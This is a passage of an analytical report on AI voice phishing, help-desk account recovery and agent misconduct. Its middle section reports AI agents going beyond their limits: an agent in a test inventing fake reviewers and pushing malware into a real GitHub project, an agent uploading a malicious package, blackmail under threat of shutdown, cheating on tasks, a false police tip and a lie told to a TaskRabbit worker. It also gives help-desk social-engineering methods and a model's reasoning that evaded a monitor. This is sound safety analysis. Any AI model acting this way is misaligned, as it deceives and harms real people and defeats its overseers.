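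Stronger warnings greatly reduced disclosure. The researchers formed four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the one before. In the first group, which heard only that a secretary should be professional, 46 people disclosed the information. In the fourth, which heard that callers had already deceived the company's staff, 20 people did.

Of the 116 people who did not give the caller the information, 48 deferred the request. For example, they offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked the caller to email the company's general address, and the automated caller hung up. This is encouraging for call-backs, because these people only had to move the request to another channel, without working out that the caller was a fraud or a machine.

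The 52 per cent figure is a poor guide to how real office staff would behave. Giving away an invented password has no real consequences, and a person playing a secretary may think the task is to be helpful. The experiment also had no human caller for comparison, so it can't show whether AI did better or worse than a person would have.

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human voices in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, but without live calls. They gave each of 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript, usually of a scam, and asked whether they would comply. For the AI scams, 16.5 per cent answered yes or were unsure, and the best AI voices did about as well as the human ones. The highest figure for any scam was 36.1 per cent, for a cloned voice in the role of a sister in distress.

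Calls that resemble an attempt to steal credentials did much worse. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the team's own summary, reports that the odds of compliance with the sister's call were 5.33 times those for a call about a payment card. That implies that only about one person in ten would or might have complied with the card call, and a call about an email account did no better. The rate on real calls may differ greatly, because participants were answering about an imagined situation with no money or account at risk.

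The survey also supports Müller and Choong's finding about distrust. Participants correctly identified AI callers 70.3 per cent of the time, but human callers only 24 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the recording. Many apparently labelled any suspicious caller as AI.

AI outperformed people at gaining compliance in an experiment reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). The 22 participants conversed for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, without knowing that either was a machine. At the end, 46 per cent complied with a request from the AI partner and 18 per cent with one from the human. That is about ten people against four, so a few different decisions would have changed the result. A week of friendly conversation is also much more like romance fraud than a help-desk call of a few minutes.

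Everyone in these AI experiments knew they were in a study. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* showed that a phone trial can be done without telling people beforehand, by testing 3,000 people at a university in 2019. A similar trial with an AI caller would give a much better idea of how real employees respond.

### Real cases and threat reports

The best-known real case combined synthetic voices and faces. Müller and Choong cite a February 2024 CNN report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The fraud took place at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. According to the Hong Kong police, the worker doubted the first message but was reassured by seeing familiar colleagues on the call, all of whom were fake. The fraud would probably have failed if the worker had hung up and called the real executive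 on a known number. The case shows that a fake video call can overcome a correct suspicion, but one success doesn't show how many such calls fail.

AI companies see many more attackers. In August 2025, Anthropic described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped romance scammers write messages. OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 concluded that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it fits data that Anthropic later gave to Verizon, in which the typical attacker asked for help with documented techniques. These reports describe how attackers use AI but, like the Arup case, don't show how often the frauds succeed.

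Security vendors report that criminals can now buy automated callers. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) relays findings from another firm, Group-IB, about a kit in which AI conducts the whole call in the voice of an invented bank employee. Abnormal, an email-security firm, has reported on another calling service, ATHR. These companies sell protection against such attacks, and the existence of a product doesn't show that its calls succeed. Attackers also don't need such a product, since the people who broke into the Dutch telecoms company Odido did so without AI.

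### The number of attempts

AI makes repeated fraud attempts cheap. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of American voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice, and Barrington and colleagues note that the man who made the recording received $150. A conversation costs more than a recording, but Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of each successful call in their experiment at $0.50 to $1.16.

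It is less clear whether this makes AI phone fraud profitable. The summary of *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* estimates that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while the AI voices would range from losing money to making $1 to $3 an hour. Even the profitable ones would need 226 to 655 days of continuous calls to repay the cost of building the system. A criminal who hires callers in a country with much lower wages might do as well without AI.

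Suppose an attacker makes 50 calls, each with a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of success. If the calls are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 64 per cent.

Now suppose that each failed call has a 20 per cent chance of being reported, and that a report ends the campaign immediately. Each call then has three possible results:

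- It succeeds, with a probability of 0.02.
- It fails and someone reports it, with a probability of 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196.
- It fails and nobody reports it, with a probability of 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784, and the attacker calls again.

The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.196), or about 9 per cent, however many calls the attacker is willing to make. In general, if *s* is the chance that a call succeeds and *r* the chance that someone reports a failed call, then:

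chance of ever succeeding = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*)

| Chance that someone reports a failed call | Success within 50 calls | Success with unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 100% |
| 1% | 52% | 67% |
| 5% | 28% | 29% |
| 20% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% |

If workers who refuse a strange request have even a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the attacker's chance of success over 50 calls falls by more than half. An organisation can therefore gain a lot by making it easy to report such requests, even if most workers who refuse one never mention it.

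These figures assume that the calls come one after another, as they would from a single human caller. Software can hold many conversations at once. If all 50 calls took place before the first report arrived, the attacker's chance would go back up to 64 per cent. In Lain and colleagues' email trial, only about a tenth of reports arrived within five minutes, so a help desk can't rely on reports alone to stop a burst of calls.

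The calls also have to be independent, which is unlikely within one organisation because its workers follow the same procedures. Suppose half of all organisations have a procedure that always stops the caller, while the other half let through 4 per cent of calls. The average is still 2 per cent, but an attacker making 50 unreported calls to one organisation would have no chance of success in the first half and an 87 per cent chance in the second. For an organisation chosen at random, the chance would be about 44 per cent instead of 64.

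Finally, a report has to stop the attacker, not just one phone number. If the attacker could start again under a new identity after every report, ten campaigns would take about 46 calls on average and have a 62 per cent chance of at least one success, almost the same as with no reporting. A help desk can prevent these repeat attempts by protecting the account instead of blocking the caller. After one suspicious request to reset Dana's password, it can refuse every further reset until someone has called her back.

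## Agents that tried to deceive people without being told to

In July 2026 an AI agent invented several people to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running the agent in a hacking exercise that did not involve the developer.

### The July 2026 incident

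AISI's *Incident Report* describes the exercise as a routine test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

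AISI had connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity in public versions of the models. AISI had not told the agents to leave live websites or real people alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. On 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

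AISI then searched the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one run. Nine runs in 43 is about 21 per cent, but that is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would behave this way, because the runs were not all independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

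In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly forbade the intended route to the data. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's analysis, reports that Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then reasoned that a machine in the exercise might fetch software from GitHub, a website where programmers publish code and propose changes to one another's projects. It picked a project belonging to people unconnected with the test, posed as a human programmer, submitted a change containing malware, and emailed the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

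An outsider opened the code in an isolated environment, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent responded to the warning by trying to discredit him from a second account. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, one invented person claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for the independent review. The maintainer refused the change, but the agent kept pressing until it reached the limit on how much text it could process and the run ended.

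Demir checked the code by running it, so his check didn't depend on knowing who had written it or whether the reviewers praising it were invented. Still, AISI judges that in several cases the attempt came close to succeeding, because it was stopped by alert people rather than by any technical barrier. Its investigation found no resulting harm in the real world.

In a technical report quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, AISI said this was the first time it had seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person in the real world. Outside experts disagreed about how far AISI was to blame. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the experiment was good science and reasonable practice, but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of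 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI has since committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls.

### Why approving code is also granting access

The agent tried to get a maintainer to approve a change to a program. It did not ask him for a password, but once a maintainer accepts a change, everyone who installs the next version runs it. On an ordinary computer, that code can usually read whatever the user can read, including saved passwords and login sessions. The maintainer is therefore an operator whose approval can give access to strangers' computers. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.

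In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. In one case, which came before the GitHub incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, one of them leaked credentials, and the model used those credentials to enter a real security company's database. Anyone can publish on PyPI, so the model didn't have to persuade a reviewer. It began inventing people on GitHub, where it needed a person's consent.

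Human attackers had already shown how much access such consent can give them. XZ Utils is a free compression tool found in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful contributions. In 2022 several other accounts, which had little history and later fell silent, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions, and in early 2024 released two that contained a backdoor. On many affected servers, it would have let anyone with a particular cryptographic key run commands without logging in.

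Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. The bad versions had reached some test releases of Linux but few systems in everyday use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Both cases involved invented bystanders meant to wear down a maintainer, but Collin faced a harder decision. Jia Tan had done more than two years of real work, and Collin was handing over an ongoing right to publish, which checking any single change could not have made safe. The agent's accounts were new, and it asked for approval of one change that a student could test. The refusal in July 2026 therefore gives some reason to hope that maintainers can resist crude attempts by agents, but it is weak evidence that they would resist patient ones.

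### Replaying the attack with more evidence

AISI wanted to know whether the agent would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. When the record of a task grows too long for the model, software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays that used the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change. The team corrected wording in the summary that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 further pieces of information, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was live.

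The agent continued from the edited summary for up to 50 steps. A second program supplied realistic responses, so nothing reached the internet. The team ran 25 replays with no additions and 25 with each of eight larger numbers of additions, up to all 16.

Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, although "continuing" here includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. When the team then added a section explicitly telling the agent not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the prohibition ever failed. The drop from 25 to 3 is just as informative, since the 16 facts about a real person had not reduced the number at all.

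Limits worked less well in the original exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in ten runs the instructions wrongly banned the network Mythos 5 needed, and that in seven of them it tried to attack that network anyway. An agent may be more willing to break a limit when it sees no other way to finish.

The team also directly questioned separate copies of the model that had the same edited summaries. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on how the question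 was worded. When the team simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed the gap.

In Hofling's study, one group of nurses predicted a refusal and a different group obeyed. Here, the same model answered the question and took the action, with the same information both times. Asking an agent whether an action would be wrong is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

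Anthropic ran its own replays for *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's study. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays that started from early points in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include the thought that real people might be harmed, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when Anthropic edited the record to show that it was dealing with real developers.

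Anthropic's tentative explanation is that an attack becomes harder to stop once it has begun. That fits AISI's replays, which also started late. But according to Bot Mutiny, the early edits changed the model's own thoughts, while the late edits changed the facts it saw. A thought that the model treats as its own may influence it more at any stage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the kind of edit.

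### One hundred simulated scenarios

The replays all came from a single incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 scenarios to see how widely the behaviour occurs. In each scenario, a model had a hacking challenge with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the environment, so no real person was involved. They tracked each run through five stages: investigating an outsider, developing an attack, creating a false identity, influencing a human reviewer, and trying to deliver malicious code. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why some runs stopped before the final stage.

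| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
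| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Delivery is the last stage, but earlier stages also matter to an operator. Opus 4.8 created a false identity in 27 per cent of its runs but influenced a reviewer in only 6 per cent. These two rates were closer together in the other models, so those models usually used the false identities they created. Opus 4.8 reasons at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on how much text it can handle. This may be why it stopped early, and longer runs might have produced higher rates at every late stage.

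Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attempted an attack, but their reasons differed. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would have been harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's outlook might go further, and OpenAI's later models did. Even for Opus 5.5, zero attempts in 300 runs leaves some doubt. A model with a true rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no attempts in 300 independent runs, and these runs were not fully independent because they repeated each of 100 scenarios three times.

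Rates also vary widely between scenarios. Anthropic built its own version of an exercise with no permitted solution, modelled on its earlier incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, not far from AISI's figure. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent, although they almost never attempted delivery in AISI's scenarios. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

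### Did the agent think the people were real?

Mythos 5 had an apparent excuse, because it called its targets "personas" and often said they were part of the exercise. The network it was attacking was simulated, and designers of such exercises sometimes include invented characters. An agent that honestly mistook a stranger for one of those characters would have made a serious error, but it would not have meant to deceive a real person.

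In July 2026 Anthropic gave much the same explanation for its own incidents: Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, and now thinks it relied too heavily on what the model said about its own beliefs. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the PyPI incident one piece at a time, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the task. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outsider would see its answer.

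Järviniemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the GitHub attack, which they attribute to "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's thinking leaned towards whatever would let it finish the task. They catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the answer that he was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence that he was simulated a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Another argument was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

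As its attack went on, the model also said more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't explain the change. In 18 of 25 replays, an AI judge found that what the agent had seen pointed away from any connection between the maintainer and the exercise, and in only one did it point towards a connection. The judge was a Claude model, and the researchers had no access to Anthropic's training data, so they present the link to training as a hypothesis. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause.

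Whatever its cause, the bias can also mislead whoever supervises the agent. Anthropic tested a monitoring model that reads an agent's reasoning after the event. It missed the PyPI attack because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that watch and block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic also treats the faulty instructions as a partial excuse, because Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and the error made success "very difficult, if not impossible". It therefore rates the overreach as somewhat less severe than in the PyPI case. But it calls the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", and says it knows of no earlier incident or internal test in which a model tried to manipulate real people in this way.

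The agent looked for another route because its task was impossible, but that doesn't explain why it lied to people along the way. AISI also found that in some runs agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Impossible tasks aren't limited to badly built tests, either. Dana's payroll agent would face one whenever somebody forgot to give it permission to open a file it needed.

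A stronger reason not to apply these results to office work is that AISI had asked the agents to hack. A model may well be more willing to deceive during a hacking task than when preparing a payroll report. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI says its findings cover only cybersecurity exercises.

### Are newer models better behaved, or better at spotting tests?

Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models attack far less often. When Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from its record, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better training may be part of the reason. It has some evidence for this, because adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic's *Introducing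 Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than other recent ones to act outside its limits.

AISI is unwilling to credit training, because the newer models are also much more likely to suspect that their conduct is being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test might behave differently in real use. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45 per cent of the time. The newer Anthropic models did both much more often.

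GPT-6 Astra instead stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the responses it was receiving were fabricated, which they were, and it still attempted delivery in almost a third. Suspicion can therefore distort the results in either direction. A model may attack more freely than it would in reality if it treats its surroundings as fake, or hold back if it treats the run as a test of its conduct.

In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models in fictional companies as email agents. In one scenario the agent learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. The researchers did not suggest blackmail, but they designed the scenario to leave the agent few other ways to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the executive in 96 per cent of runs. In another version, which asked the model to consider whether it was in a test, it made the threat in 55 per cent of the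 runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

Recent models may behave differently when they are simply told about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 per cent to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the work tentative, and cheating on a task is not the same as deceiving a person.

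*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic measures how often its models notice tests but says little about how much this changes what they do. Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 show that in 43 per cent of audit records, signs inside the model connected awareness of a test to a choice it made. A higher figure makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't by itself mean worse conduct in real use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is reviewing the AISI incident independently. This is useful because Anthropic is assessing its own product and AISI is investigating an exercise it designed.

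### Has an agent talked a help desk into giving it a credential?

Neither AISI's summary of its incident nor Anthropic's account of its own four incidents includes a case of an agent getting a credential from a help desk on its own initiative. The agents looked for credentials on machines instead. Anthropic examined eight other Mythos 5 runs from AISI's exercise, and XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly tried to guess the test computer's password. It also tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was also an attack on machines.

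Agents have also deceived people for purposes other than getting credentials. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, one of its models had used an online form to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The company took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called unacceptable. The tip could have wasted detectives' time, but it gave the model no access to anything.

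The closest precedent for a person handing over a proof is from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The solution was a credential in the broad sense, since the website would accept it as proof that a human was present. But a researcher carried out the web steps for the model and gave it hints, so the episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie when questioned, but shows much less about what it would have done alone.

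The lack of a help-desk case is only weak evidence that agents don't try. Hacking exercises consist mainly of machines, so an agent usually has nobody to ask for a password reset. Anthropic searched much more widely, scanning about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity, and found no further incidents as serious as its four. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that wrote to its own company's help desk over an internal chat system.

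Companies that use agents may not be able to tell either. If Dana's payroll agent sent a request from her account, it would look to the help desk as if Dana had sent it. To count such cases, the company would have to record whether Dana or her agent wrote each request, and the help-desk worker would need to see that record before granting the request.

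## Help desks and account recovery

A help-desk worker who gets a request in Dana's name often can't tell whether it came from Dana, her payroll agent or an impostor, so the worker has to rely on the checks the company requires. Those checks are important because account recovery replaces the proofs of identity that normally protect the account.

### What the desk checks and changes

Suppose someone calls the help desk, gives Dana's name and says her phone is gone. The help desk worker finds Dana's account and checks the caller's identity. If the caller passes, the worker removes the old phone from the account, registers a new device and often sets a temporary password. The worker may also change the phone number on Dana's record. Afterwards the company should tell Dana what changed, using contact details it held before the call.

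Losing one proof is much less serious than losing both. If Dana has forgotten her password but still has her phone, she can use the phone to show who she is. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) doesn't count this as account recovery, because she can still prove the account is hers and is only adding a new password. An impostor who got a new password would still need her phone. But when a caller claims to have lost both proofs, the worker has to replace both without being able to use either one to check the caller.

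A hardware key doesn't prevent this. At each login, the service checks that the user holds the key registered to the account, but it can't check whether the right person registered it. If the worker registers an impostor's key as Dana's, the impostor can pass every login check on the genuine site, even though the login method is phishing-resistant.

An impostor who gets Dana's phone number changed can also defeat later checks, because a worker who calls Dana back will reach the impostor. The desk should treat a change of contact details as seriously as a reset, and confirm it through the old details.

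Mandiant's Kutscher told The Register that some callers in 2025 asked help desks to register attackers' devices, and that "an IT help desk, by default, tries to help" (summarised in Briefly's *Voice phishing skyrockets as smooth crims talk their way in*).

### Four attacks, and how much is known about each

In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Rob Elsey, chief digital information officer of the British retailer Co-op, told MPs that an impostor had posed as an employee, passed the identity check by correctly answering several security questions, and got the employee's account reset. The intruder began misusing the account about an hour later, on 25 April 2025. Automatic alerts reached the security team within minutes, and the Co-op kept the attackers from deploying ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays. The attackers still copied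 members' names, addresses and dates of birth, and the company needed about two weeks to restore the affected systems.

Marks and Spencer (M&S) was attacked a week earlier. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee at the same hearing that intruders got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a specific person whose details they had, and a third party was involved. M&S discovered them two days later and shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack. TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025) reports that the company could take no online orders for more than six weeks.

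Norman did not tell MPs what the impostor had asked for or name the third party, so his evidence confirms impersonation but not a help-desk reset. He relied on security advisers to identify the attackers. M&S estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit, about a third of the £870 million it had made the year before. It expected to recover up to half of the loss through insurance, cost savings and other measures.

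Clorox, an American maker of household goods, is suing Cognizant, which ran its help desk, over an attack in August 2023. Clorox alleges that a criminal phoned the desk and that Cognizant's staff gave him access without asking anything to verify his identity. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), the staff allegedly changed passwords, multi-factor sign-in settings and phone numbers. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the complaint includes partial transcripts of three calls.

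In a statement printed by The Register (2025), Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's own defences inept, but neither accepted nor denied Clorox's account of the calls.

*Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reported on 25 March 2026 that a California judge had dismissed one claim, intentional misrepresentation, and let most of the suit continue. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists the other claims as breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and gross negligence. The ruling did not decide whether the calls happened as Clorox describes.

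Clorox is claiming $380 million for its losses, including more than $49 million spent on repairing the damage, according to the security site CISO2CISO. A court may award less. Clorox also refers to insurance recoveries for the attack in its results for the 2025 financial year, so its net loss may be smaller.

The attack on MGM Resorts, the casino company, is the most famous of the four examples and the least well documented. In October 2023, MGM told investors that the attack, which happened the month before, would reduce its earnings by about $100 million, but it did not explain in that disclosure how the intruders got in. The popular story of a brief call to the help desk comes from a social-media post that relayed the attackers' account. Trusona links the attack to Scattered Spider and repeats a reported cost of over $100 million, but it adds no first-hand evidence and has a commercial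 interest in such stories because it sells identity checks.

These losses aren't directly comparable, since one is a forecast of lost profit, another is a legal claim and the third is an estimate of lost earnings. They also depend on much more than the quality of a help desk. The Co-op noticed misuse within minutes and M&S took two days, which may partly explain why the Co-op escaped ransomware. The two companies' systems also differed. Elsey credited the Co-op's strict separation of its networks, while Norman said old, interconnected systems at M&S had made an intruder harder to contain.

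### What governments advise

The main official guidance on these attackers is *Scattered Spider* (2023, last updated 29 July 2025), a joint advisory by the FBI, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency), and Canadian, Australian and British agencies. The advisory describes a group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks. Its members pose as employees and often call several times, using the early calls to learn how the desk handles resets.

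A help desk worker who takes only one of those calls may see nothing wrong, because the caller has not asked for access. If workers record every unusual question about reset procedures, a colleague who takes a later call can see the pattern.

The advisory recommends phishing-resistant sign-in, offline backups, limits on which software can run, monitoring for risky logins, and training against fraudulent calls. Most of these measures protect the login page or limit the damage after a break-in. None sets a standard for deciding whether a caller is really an employee. On that subject, the agencies refer readers to advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 4 May 2025.

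In *Incidents impacting retailers*, Ellison and Whitehouse urge organisations to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with greater privileges. They also recommend checking that access to administrator accounts is legitimate. The NCSC could not yet say whether the attacks on British retailers were linked. Its advice identifies the right problem but leaves each organisation to decide how its help desk should verify a caller's identity.

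Administrator accounts deserve the most protection, but an organisation can't safely neglect ordinary accounts, because one is enough for an intruder to start with. According to the advisory, intruders already inside a company use its internal messaging tools to persuade other employees to give them more access.

### What each check proves

Questions about personal details, such as a date of birth or home address, prove only that the caller knows the answers. Criminals can find many of these answers on social media or in leaked databases, and the data stolen from the Co-op's members would help someone answer similar questions elsewhere. Help desks still ask them partly because honest users can usually answer in under a minute.

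An employee number has the same weakness, because colleagues, suppliers and anyone who has seen a badge or payslip may know it. Carrier Management gives the employee number and the manager's name as examples of what Cognizant's staff could have asked for. A prepared impostor might well have known both, so even if Clorox proves that nobody asked any questions, these two might not have prevented the attack. An honest user can give the number quickly, unless it is on a badge that went missing with the phone.

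Asking a caller more questions may add little security. Suppose that one impostor in five has a file containing all of an employee's details, and the others have nothing. One question stops four in five impostors, and ten questions stop no more, because an impostor with the file can answer them all. Adding a different kind of check that lets through one impostor in twenty, whether or not they have the file, cuts the share who get through from 20 per cent to 1 per cent.

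Recognising a voice requires no effort from the user, but it is very weak evidence of identity now that attackers can clone voices. McWalters concludes that people can no longer trust a familiar voice on the phone.

On a video call, the worker can compare the caller's face with a staff photograph if the company has a good one on file. Synthetic video can defeat this check, as it did in the Arup fraud. An honest user needs a few minutes and a working camera, and may not have a camera if they have just lost the device it was on.

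A call-back to a number on record proves that whoever answers controls that number, and an impostor can't pass it by learning more about Dana. The check fails if someone has recently changed the number on file, or if criminals have persuaded Dana's phone company to transfer her number to their own phone, a tactic the FBI and CISA say Scattered Spider has used.

Honest callers are a bigger practical problem, because many of them contact the desk after losing the phone that the worker would ring. The company therefore needs a second contact on record for each employee, such as a home number or a workplace line. The check takes a few minutes if Dana has a second contact on record, but otherwise she stays locked out until the desk finds another way to identify her.

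The desk can also ask Dana's manager to confirm the request, using contact details from the company directory and not from the caller. But the manager may say yes without having spoken to Dana, and an intruder who controls the manager's account can say yes too. Sending the manager a short-lived code to pass on to Dana is safer, because the manager then has to reach her. NIST's guidelines include a similar method, in which the user names trusted associates in advance to receive such codes. Dana may have to wait hours if her manager is asleep or on leave.

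A photograph of an identity document proves only that the caller has the photograph, so remote checking services also ask for a live selfie and compare the two faces. Forged documents and synthetic images can sometimes fool these checks, so NextgenID (2026), which sells them, overstates their value when it argues that they close the gap left by personal questions "entirely". The desk must also match the result to its own records, since another person with Dana's name could present a genuine passport. The user needs the document and a camera, and has to share sensitive data with whoever runs the check.

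Appearing in person is the hardest check for a distant criminal to pass, and an attacker can't easily repeat it at hundreds of companies. Somebody still has to compare the visitor with a photograph or know the employee by sight, because physical presence alone doesn't prove identity. In Bullée's experiment, more than half of the unwarned staff gave their office key to a stranger who came to their door. For an employee who works from home, the trip could take most of a day. A company with many sites, such as M&S with about a thousand, can shorten the trip by letting a local manager confirm the employee's identity.

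For most accounts, a call-back to a second contact offers the best balance of security and speed, with a code sent through the manager as the fallback. An administrator who can shut down the whole company should expect a slower check, either in person or with a document and a live comparison, even when the delay is inconvenient. These recommendations are based on how the checks work, because companies rarely publish how many impostors each check has stopped.

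### NIST's rules for recovery

NIST's guidelines, formally SP 800-63B-4, are much more specific than the Scattered Spider advice. They apply to US federal agencies' online services, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. NIST accepts four main ways to recover an account:

- a saved code that the user received in advance and kept offline
- a code issued during recovery and sent to an address on record
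- a code sent to a trusted associate
- a repeat of the original identity check.

Personal questions are not on the list. A service may add its own method, such as a conversation with a support worker, but it must first analyse the risk and document the method.

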